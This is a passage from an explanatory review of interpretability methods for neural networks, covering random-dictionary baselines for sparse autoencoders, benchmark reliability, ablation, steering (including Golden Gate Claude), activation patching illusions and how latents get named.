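No restricted version matched fully trained dictionaries on everything. In tests on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

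The editing scores average two results, whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The frozen decoder's gain above 0.5 was only about a quarter of the trained dictionary's. On the later Gemma layer, the trained dictionary scored 0.51 and the restricted ones 0.49 to 0.51, so close to 0.5 that the comparison could hardly have shown a difference.

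### How random is a frozen dictionary?

The soft-frozen decoder's match on causal editing is the most striking result, but this decoder is also the least random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.09. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the similarity to 0.67, just short of the usual 0.7 threshold for a match.

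Korznikov and colleagues defend the limit by calculating that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within 0.8 of any of the random directions is less than 1 in 10^315, so no soft-frozen latent could point exactly along it. That is correct, but a latent can be useful for editing a feature without pointing exactly along it.

They also tried tighter limits. At a limit of 0.95, which lets each direction move up to 18 degrees from its random start, the editing score was 0.68. A completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random start scored 0.56, so allowing this movement closed about three quarters of the gap to the trained dictionary. That share is uncertain because scores varied by up to 0.05 between seeds, but small learned adjustments seem to matter a great deal for editing. The adjustments did not help with sparse probing, where the score was 0.64 at the tighter limit and 0.67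 with the frozen decoder. This supports the criticism of sparse probing as a measure of whether the directions are right.

Even the strictly frozen versions learn something, because each has one half that trains normally. The interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A dictionary with random directions and a trained encoder can therefore contain latents that respond consistently to, for example, expressions of time. Scores did drop when the researchers randomised the encoder instead, with only about 30 percent of latents scoring above 0.7.

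A weak measure also does not show that the latents are meaningless. If students who took a course score the same on a test as students who did not, the course may have taught nothing, or the test may have covered something else. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves.

Comparing random and learned features on several measures can help. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studied a model that predicts how diseases progress and found that random features beat the autoencoder's latents on some measures of association with medical categories. But the random features left 67 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.2 percent for the autoencoder. Frozen dictionaries are also becoming ordinary practice. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) included 18 training runs with frozen decoders alongside 90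 ordinary ones.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a measure that does separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Li removed a latent from a vision model, separately removed its closest match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs of trained latents passed, depending on the model and layer, but none did when the second dictionary had random directions. That result was almost guaranteed by geometry, because at the layer where Li removed the latents, a pair needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.87 to come that close, and the best of 6,144 random directions would reach only about 0.14. A second control is more informative. Li kept the trained dictionaries but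 shuffled the pairs, and again none passed, so removing an arbitrary trained latent does not have the same effect.

### Are the benchmarks reliable?

If random dictionaries score nearly as well as trained ones, the benchmark may be at fault. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin repeated each test on the same dictionary with different seeds, tracked scores during training, and compared scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

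Chanin repeated the tests and found that, for sparse probing with one latent, two single runs have to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. This was measured on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues used, where their headline gap was 0.03. They averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but their result still partly reflects the test's limited ability to distinguish dictionaries. A newer version uses 113 data sets instead of 5 and can detect a difference of 0.004.

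Two of the six tests did much worse. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one class, such as a profession, and checks that the model keeps its information about other classes. Spurious correlation removal takes a probe trained on biased data, such as examples in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the latents for gender. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better.

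On synthetic data, Chanin could include a perfect dictionary made of the true features. With the standard setting of 10 removed latents, spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Sparse probing did better, and its scores generally rose with the true quality of the dictionary. But with 16 latents, almost every trained dictionary scored above 99 percent accuracy at recognising single features, even though the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

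Chanin also trained four variants of one type of autoencoder with three seeds each. On several tests, a different variant ranked first with each seed, so the result of a single comparison would have depended mostly on the seed. Chanin could not check the audit's interpretability and editing tests against known features because those tests need real language. The training comparisons also used only one language model.

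### Beating chance but not the null

Many of these results are better than chance but no better than those from a random network or dictionary. A probing result of this kind is still evidence that the property can be decoded, but not that the network learned to represent it, because the input and the architecture may be enough to make it decodable.

Failing to beat a random network also doesn't show that the trained network makes no use of the property. BERT may well rely on the word "awful" when it classifies a review, even if a probe can read the word just as easily from random activations. The test compares only what a probe can read, and a random network has no useful behaviour to explain. A trained network may also fail to beat the random one because the sample is small or both scores are close to the ceiling.

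Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a scale. The floor is the best score possible from simple inputs that the researcher names in advance, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The useful figure is how far up this range the probe gets:

U = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small networks that combined the results of several studies into one estimate. On a new kind of data, a probe's R² for one important quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78 percent of the range between floor and ceiling on the original data and 82 percent on the new data. The new data contained less information about the quantity, and the network represented about the same share of it. Without the floor and ceiling, the drop in R² would have looked like a deterioration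 in the representation.

Garg also re-examined four influential studies that had reported representations of geography, the state of an Othello board, truth, and users' demographics in language models. Some of the claims held up against a baseline calculated from the text alone, while the text largely explained others. This kind of baseline does not require a random network, but it guards against the same mistake of crediting the model with information that was already easy to read from its input.

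When a result does not beat the null, a researcher can look for a task in which the words alone do not reveal the answer. For deception, suppose a model opens the sales report or the budget report, then says which one it opened. After opening the sales report, it might truthfully say "sales" or falsely say "budget". Across the four combinations of report opened and report named, each word is equally common in honest and false cases, so no linear probe on word counts can separate the two. If a probe separates them in the trained model but fails in randomised copies, training has probably contributed something beyond the words.

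## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A probe can detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, each layer contains a block that expands an activation to 3,072 numbers and then compresses the result to 768. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that the compression discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so changing the numbers along a discarded direction doesn't change the block's output. A probe can still use that direction, so it could detect deception perfectly along a direction that has no effect on anything the model writes.

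To show that a model uses a feature, researchers therefore have to intervene on it as well as observe it. They have three main ways to do this. Ablation lets them predict only that something will change, steering lets them predict which way the output will move, and swapping lets them predict the new answer.

| Intervention | What researchers do | What an effect shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
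| Ablation | Remove a direction or fix it at a constant | The output depends on something at this place | What the direction stands for |
| Steering | Add a direction or clamp it | Later layers can respond to the direction | Whether they do so at ordinary strengths |
| Swapping | Insert the value from a different input | The inserted value can change the answer in the predicted way | Whether it did so by the usual route |

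### Selective neurons that hardly mattered

Researchers first ran into this problem with single neurons. Much early interpretability work highlighted neurons that responded to one kind of picture, or to the sentiment of a review. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether image networks depended on their selective units more than on the others. They measured selectivity as

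selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to cats scores 1. The researchers then fixed one unit at a time at zero and measured how much worse the network did.

A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much removing it hurt the network's performance. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with almost no effect. In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues caution that they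 studied selectivity for whole classes, such as cats, and that the result may not extend to features such as edges.

They also found that fixing units at their average activity did more damage than fixing them at zero. An ablation score therefore partly reflects the replacement value the researcher chose.

Activity is also a poor guide to the effect of a sparse autoencoder's latents, as Guo and colleagues' tests suggested. On two prompts for Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a correlation of 0.12 between how strongly a latent was active and the effect of ablating it. Attribution, which uses gradients to estimate that effect, had a correlation of about 0.81 with it.

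Ablation can only show how a trained network performs after part of it is removed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested whether networks need to develop selective units at all, by adding a term to the training objective that penalised selectivity. In one network, this cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 percent. Another network became over 2 percent more accurate when its selectivity was reduced. Selectivity also fell in combinations of neurons, so it had not merely shifted there from single neurons.

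A network can therefore learn to classify pictures well without selective units, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has, so removing them after training might lower its accuracy.

### Backup pathways

An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature. Suppose a network stores "the user wants French" in two places, and a later layer answers in French if either is active. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both switches the answer to English. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because the effect has more than one sufficient cause.

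Leavitt and Morcos suspect that redundancy of this kind explains why earlier ablation studies disagreed. They cite work by Amjad and colleagues, whose results matched the 2018 finding when they removed units one at a time, but suggested that selectivity was beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively. Measuring only overall accuracy can also hide an effect. When Zhou and colleagues ablated class-selective units, accuracy fell for some classes and rose for others, so overall accuracy often stayed the same.

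Some backups become active only after another component is removed. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive later parts of a language model compensated for a missing earlier component. Measuring activity in the intact model would not reveal such a backup.

Removing several latents together can expose redundancy, but a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous, so researchers need some idea of which latents belong together before they start. They can also prevent later components from compensating by holding them at the values they had before the ablation.

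Suppose a researcher ablates a latent labelled "deception". If the model deceives just as often afterwards, the ablation may have removed only one of several copies of the feature. If the model deceives less often, the latent probably contributes to deception, but the researcher still has to check that the model has not become worse at answering in general.

### Good probes and good steering directions

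Researchers often train a probe and then steer with the same direction, but the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes it. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus a disturbance that varies from text to text. The second is the disturbance alone. The average true statement differs from the average false one only in the first number, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). But the best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the disturbance, so its direction is (1, −1).

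If later layers read only the first number, a push of length 1 along the mean difference changes that number by 1, while the same push along the probe's direction changes it by 0.71. If later layers do the same subtraction as the probe, the probe's direction works better, changing the result by 1.41 rather than 1. The probe is perfectly accurate in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show which direction will steer better.

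Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses in three language models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They calculated a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. A small λ corrects strongly for this variation, as the subtraction does in the example. As λ grows, the direction turns towards the plain mean difference.

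A stronger push usually has a larger effect on everything, so the researchers compared directions using pushes that had equal side effects. They measured side effects as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Measure | Best probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing score (AUROC) | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
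| Steering effect, truthfulness | 21–64% | 100% |
| Steering effect, sentiment | 99–111% | 100% |

For truthfulness, a probe that detected the concept almost perfectly had only a weak effect on the model's answers when used for steering. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two had 27 to 56 percent more effect than the mean difference. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. The general pattern was more stable. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction either matched the best probing directions or lay beyond them, towards the mean difference. The study calculated its probes from a formula, so a probe trained in the usual way might give a different direction.

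Probing and steering also differed when the researchers used a linear map to carry directions from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the receiving model's above-chance probing score. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of this loss may come from the maps, but directions for reading a concept can still transfer between models better than directions for changing it.

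The mean difference between positive and negative examples is also an unreliable steering direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the examples lay and how well the resulting direction steered. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, the mean difference pushed the model towards the opposite of the intended behaviour at most layers. In those cases, a researcher who named the direction after the examples used to calculate it would have got its effect backwards.

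### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known steering demonstration is Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, from May 2024. The company's researchers had trained a dictionary of about 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. At every position in the text, the researchers clamped this latent at 10 times the highest value they had observed in the dictionary's training data. They left unchanged the part of the activation that the dictionary could not rebuild. Claude then began to identify itself as the bridge.

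Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model for 24 hours. According to *Golden Gate Claude*, this version recommended spending ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations.

The demonstration is good evidence that later layers can respond to this direction in a way related to the bridge. The researchers chose the label from texts that activated the latent, before they steered the model, and the steered output matched it. Steering a badly mislabelled latent would be unlikely to produce stories about the right bridge.

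The intervention is weaker evidence about what the latent does in ordinary use. The latent is also strongly active when someone asks Claude about the bridge, but Claude does not then claim to be a bridge. That claim, at least, must come from the size of the intervention or from applying it everywhere in the text.

Large values can have effects that ordinary values never have. For example, a later neuron that switches on only when the latent exceeds five times its usual maximum would switch on under the clamp but never on normal text. Interference between directions also grows. If another latent's direction has a similarity of 0.1 with the bridge direction, clamping the bridge latent at 10 times its usual maximum raises the reading along the other direction by an amount equal to that maximum.

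*Scaling Monosemanticity* states that interesting results typically required setting a latent outside its observed range, while values around 100 times the observed maximum made the model repeat the same token or produce other nonsense. The researchers suspect they needed large values because they changed one latent at a time, whereas related latents are normally active together. This is plausible, and raising a whole group of related latents within their normal ranges would test it. If that had the expected effect, the behaviour would come from the group, and "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" would be a misleading name for any one of its members.

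The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the demonstration covers only a small part of the latent's activity. It estimates by eye, from a graph in the paper, that fewer than 10 percent of the latent's activations are strong enough to fit its name. The demonstration clamped the latent at 10 times its maximum, and the post contrasts this with a tenth of the maximum, a value a hundred times smaller. A reply to the post points out that removing weak activations affects a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, so counting activations exaggerates the problem. The weak activations still have some effect, though, which the demonstration did not test.

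The same paper has better evidence for some less famous latents. One was active on code that defines or calls a function for adding numbers. It was among the ten latents with the highest attribution when Claude worked out the result of such a function, which is evidence about its role in the model's ordinary operation. When the researchers clamped it on code that did not involve addition, Claude treated the code as if it did. Another latent was active on errors in code. Raising it made Claude report an error in correct code, and lowering it on faulty code made Claude predict the output that correct code would have produced. For both latents, more than one result connects the inputs that activate them with their effects on the output.

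### Controls for steering

The simplest control is a random vector of equal size, because any large change to a model's activations may change what it writes. *Angular Steering* (2025) changes behaviour by rotating activations within a plane. When the researchers chose the plane at random, five of six models showed little or no steering effect, and the sixth model's behaviour changed erratically. This supports the view that steering depends on choosing the right direction, at least for the behaviour tested.

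Random directions can also have effects that look meaningful. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Among wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, steering with the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points. With stronger steering, however, random directions also turned many more inconsistent answers than consistent ones into "I don't know". Without this control, a researcher might have concluded that the mean difference identifies the model's uncertain answers, when steering in almost any direction can change them.

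The side effects need measuring, as they did in that study, because a model that can no longer write sentences will stop lying without becoming more honest. The check on unrelated text has limits, because two directions could disturb Wikipedia sentences equally but damage the task by different amounts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* offers one explanation for unwanted effects. Typically 1 to 5 percent of a steering vector's squared length lay along directions to which the model's behaviour was extremely sensitive, and removing that part made steering more robust.

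A dose curve would address the main doubt about Golden Gate Claude. The researcher sets the latent to a quarter, half and all of its observed maximum, then to larger values, and records the output each time. If mentions of the bridge increase steadily up to the maximum, the latent probably affects them in ordinary use. If nothing happens until the value is several times the maximum, the experiment shows only how the network reacts to activations it never normally produces. Results can depend on the strength chosen, as they did for the four "deception" directions described earlier, which beat random directions only at the milder strength.

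### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers can avoid arbitrary strengths by using values that the network computed itself. In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, they take a value from one run and insert it into another:

1. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. They run it on "The Colosseum is in" and put the saved activation in the same component's place.
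3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", something in that component can determine the location.

Swapping activations is a more specific test than steering, because the researcher predicts a particular wrong answer. Swapping a whole component does not show which part of it matters, so researchers also swap only the value along a single direction in the activation. The result combines two activations in a way the network may never have produced for any input.

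Makelov and colleagues showed that such a mixture can create the appearance of a feature. Suppose one part of a network determines whether the answer is in French or English, and another part holds two numbers. The first number is 1 for French prompts and −1 for English ones, but no later layer uses it. The second number is 0 for every prompt, but later layers would switch the answer to French if it rose to 1. The pair is therefore (1, 0) for a French prompt and (−1, 0) for an English one. The table shows what happens when a researcher moves values from the French prompt into the English one.

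| Swapped part | Activation after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | English |
| First number | (1, 0) | English |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | English |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | English |
| Value along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | French |

In the last row, the French activation is 0.71 along the diagonal direction and the English one is −0.71. The swap adds the difference of 1.41 along that direction, which adds 1 to both numbers. Only the first number differs between the prompts, and only the second affects the answer. The swap therefore changes the answer through a pathway that the network never uses on its own, and the researcher might mistakenly report a "French feature" along the diagonal.

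Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the position of the repeated name to heads in later layers, which use it to choose the answer. The MLP block in layer 8, which has 3,072 hidden units, had seemed to contribute very little.

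The researchers searched for directions with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping along it makes the model behave as if the names were in the other order. They scored each swap by the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score of 0 percent means the preference is unchanged, and a score above 100 percent means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

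| Swapped part | Wide block in layer 8 | Main activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the wide block, replacing the whole activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, while swapping along one direction removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, as in the two-number example. In the main activation, the direction worked almost as well without the part that is mapped to zero, which is good evidence for a real feature of name position there. Makelov and colleagues also argue that dormant pathways explain why researchers can change a fact by editing weights that do not appear to store it.

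The failed swap of a whole block could have another explanation. The block might contain two active directions whose effects normally cancel out, and swapping along only one would upset the balance. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, because similar directions should exist in every such block between two components that exchange a feature.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who included some of the developers of distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions would also reject correct explanations. They used a tiny network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Only the third number carries the input to the output. Swapping it from an input of 5 into an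 input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. After Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third number's direction that the output weights ignore, the swap changed the output only to 1.8. Because the direction kept only a fifth of its effect, the test would count it as an illusion even though it is correct.

The objection holds for this network. By the same arithmetic, the supposedly illusory direction, a diagonal through the first two numbers, keeps two fifths of its effect, so the test favours the wrong direction. Rescaling what is left of each direction to length one before swapping preserves the full effect of both, so the test still cannot separate them. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the three numbers can exchange the directions' roles. However, this network has only one output, and the test did separate the two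 directions in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also doubted that the direction in the wide block was important, because swapping along it changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. They took this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three with effects of this size could together reverse it. A direction with a moderate effect can therefore matter, but the weak result is poor evidence of how often illusions mislead researchers who insist on high accuracy.

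Part of the disagreement is about the word "illusion". Both sides accept that swapping along such a direction can change the output, and Wu and colleagues consider this an ordinary fact about the geometry of representations. Changing the output may be enough for someone who wants to control a model. But calling the direction in layer 8 "the model's name-position feature" would imply that the model uses it when nobody intervenes, which the experiment does not support.

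*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of interventions push activations away from those a network normally produces. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. The two cases are hard to tell apart, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), because nobody has a list of which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Without such a list, a method for detecting misleading interventions can't be checked.

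### Fitting an algorithm to any network

Some researchers go beyond claiming that one direction matters and propose that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They test this through causal abstraction, using an alignment map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They swap a variable's value in the algorithm, make the corresponding swap in the network, and check whether both give the same answer. The share of matching answers is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

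One standard task gives a network two pairs of items. The correct answer is yes if the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. For the pairs A, A and B, C, only the first pair is equal, so the answer is no. The network could solve the task by storing a variable for each pair that records whether its items are equal. In that algorithm, replacing the first pair's variable with "not equal" from another input should change the answer to yes, because the two variables now agree. If replacing part of the network's activation with the same part from that other input has the same effect, the network seems to store the first pair's variable there.

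Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, and under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task fits any network that solves it. Passing the test then shows almost nothing about which algorithm the network uses. The most important assumptions are that every layer preserves all information about the input, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

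The proof relies on the map being unrestricted. If each input produces a unique activation, the map can work like a lookup table that identifies the input and supplies the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can return an activation that already leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore make the algorithm fit perfectly, whatever method the network uses.

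Sutter and colleagues call this proof a form of extreme overfitting, because the map needs perfect information about the network. Nothing guarantees that researchers could learn such a map from limited data, but the experiments show that they often can. Using small reversible networks as maps, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80 percent accuracy on held-out examples of the equality task for a network with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, they reached 100 percent with randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size they tried. These models cannot do the task, so they cannot contain an algorithm for solving it. The researchers could also fit maps to trained models that had failed to learn the task.

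Even flexible maps did not fit one proposed algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first item to an intermediate variable. Its accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every map. The researchers attribute this to maps that were too small, since the first item's identity seemed to be present in the activations. The choice of map also changed where variables appeared to be located. With linear maps, accuracy on the other two algorithms fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggested that their variables were no longer easy to find there. Nonlinear maps eliminated this drop.

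The problem resembles the one Hewitt and Liang found with probes, where a powerful probe can learn the answers itself, and the same kind of control helps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even at the start, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Therefore, only the linear result is evidence that training arranged the information in a way the proposed algorithm describes.

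## Testing whether the name fits

A latent can recur with every seed, beat every null model and change the model's answers, and still have the wrong name. If researchers relabelled a "deception" latent "formality", those results would not change. Researchers have to test the name separately, by using it to predict which texts will activate the latent.

### How latents get their names

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, labels latents in the usual way, by having a language model propose a label from a latent's strongest examples. The researchers first condense these examples into a short summary and, where possible, compare the label with the description on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. They treat the labels as "brief interpretability anchors", not as definitive names.

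Many researchers then score the label on further text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses a typical arrangement, with 40 examples for writing the label, 50 for testing it, and a random selection of passages that do not activate the latent. There are three common kinds of score:

- Detection: a language model reads the label and a passage, and judges whether the passage activates the latent.
- Fuzzing: some words in the passage carry marks, and the language model judges whether the marked words fit the label.
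- Simulation: the language model predicts how active the latent is at each word, and the score is the correlation with the real values.

Some public labels have had no such check. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up the four latents its method ranked highest. Neuronpedia had no recorded activations for three of them. One of these had no description, and nobody could verify the descriptions of the other two. The fourth had a description and recorded activations, but it activated most strongly on spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which did not clearly match the description.

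### What a high score can hide

The strongest examples are a tiny part of what a latent responds to. If it is active on 10,000 words, the top 20 make up 0.2 percent of them. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) therefore tests each tenth of the activation range separately. A language model is given five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the odd one out. If the latent's passages have something in common only at the top of its range, the model will do badly on the lower tenths. Because the test uses no label, it can show whether there is something to name but not what to name it.

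Random negatives also weaken the test, because they rarely reveal that a label is too broad. Suppose a latent responds only to lies about money, but its label is "deception". Lies about other things would expose the mistake, because the label predicts activity and the latent is inactive. If one passage in a thousand contains such a lie, a random sample of 50 negatives will miss them all 95 percent of the time.

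Testing a label on new text may not reveal that it is too broad if the text comes from the same source. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the source, the label will probably be "Tom", and it will get a perfect score on new text from that source. In an informal check, the researchers asked language models to turn some of their labels into exact search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their latents almost perfectly, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

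The evidence for a label is even weaker when researchers support it with the same examples that suggested it. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of sparse autoencoder research, calls this circular. It adds that researchers rarely test a "deception" latent on sarcasm, fiction or hypothetical cases, and that most papers do not state what result would count against the label.

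Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. Dictionaries with frozen random directions scored nearly as well as trained ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the number of marked words could reveal the answer in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2. The software marked an average of 1.9 words in passages that activated the latent and 3.6 in those that did not, and within each test all the non-activating passages had the same number of marks. A rule that was given this number and classified every passage with that many marks as non-activating reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages). Language models given the labels reached 0.838. A version of the rule that used only the unlabelled marks scored 0.902 on new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

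Chen did not find that the language models were counting marks, and when he tested one without the clue, its score did not change. On ordinary passages without such clues, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the latents' real activity at 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels do carry information. But a score of 0.84 means little by itself, and Chen recommends reporting it beside the best score possible without the label. He did not show that published rankings of dictionaries or latents are wrong.

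A more demanding test is to write new text from the label and see whether the latent responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested two labels from Neuronpedia this way. The first latent was labeled "web development instructions", but texts on that topic did not activate it because it responded to code in one programming language, Dart. The second was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

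Which name scores best depends on the test. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) compared the names that did best at detection with those that did best at generating text that activates the latent. Broad names such as "technical explanations" tended to do better at detection, because they cover more of the positives and rarely lose points on random negatives. More specific names, such as the history of Windows, did better at generation. In the examples shown, the best name on one test scored almost zero on the other, but the researchers had picked these examples for their large gap.

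A label can also be too broad in a way that shows up only when the latent is tested in another language. If a latent labeled "Olympic athletes" responds to them mainly in English, it needs a narrower name. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured how often latents with labels such as "Olympic athletes" and "diseases and conditions" failed to activate when the same meaning was expressed in a different form. At layer 16, they missed 14.8 percent of cases when the text stayed in English and 21.0 percent in Serbian. At layer 53, they missed 30.1 percent in Serbian, about four times the English rate at that layer.

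### One neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a Google paper written before sparse autoencoders became common, showed the danger of relying on one collection of text. It examined single neurons in BERT's last layer. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described events on particular dates, such as a 1940 air battle. In novels, they were about people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a convincing name for the neuron.

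The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was a random sample or the top ten for some direction. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions, and 14 percent of the random samples. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four collections. A clear pattern in the top examples is no evidence that a direction is special, because a random direction would probably have one too.

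The same direction in BERT can match different topics in different collections of text. Suppose BERT represented each sentence with just two numbers, placing Quora questions about songs at (3, 5) and those about cooking at (1, 5), and Wikipedia sentences about dated events at (3, −5) and those about biology at (1, −5). Along the direction (1, 0), questions about songs score highest on Quora and sentences about dated events score highest on Wikipedia, both at 3. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along a direction tend to share a topic. The collections also occupy different regions, so the topic changes from one to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues confirmed that a linear classifier could tell the four collections apart with high accuracy.

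Some directions did have a consistent relationship with particular words, at least within one collection. For instance, the word "quick" became steadily rarer among Quora questions as the activity of neuron 275 rose. Latents may be less prone to the illusion than BERT's neurons because they are inactive on most text, but checking a name against only one collection does not test for the illusion.

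### The "starts with S" latent

A name can also fit nearly every input that activates a latent and still be wrong, because it also fits inputs that don't activate it. *A is for Absorption* found real cases of absorption by studying how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letters of words. First letters are a useful test case because everyone agrees on which words start with S.

In one dictionary, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S words it detects with the share of its activations that are correct, is 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 is active instead. It responds to variants of "short", so it would naturally be labeled "short".

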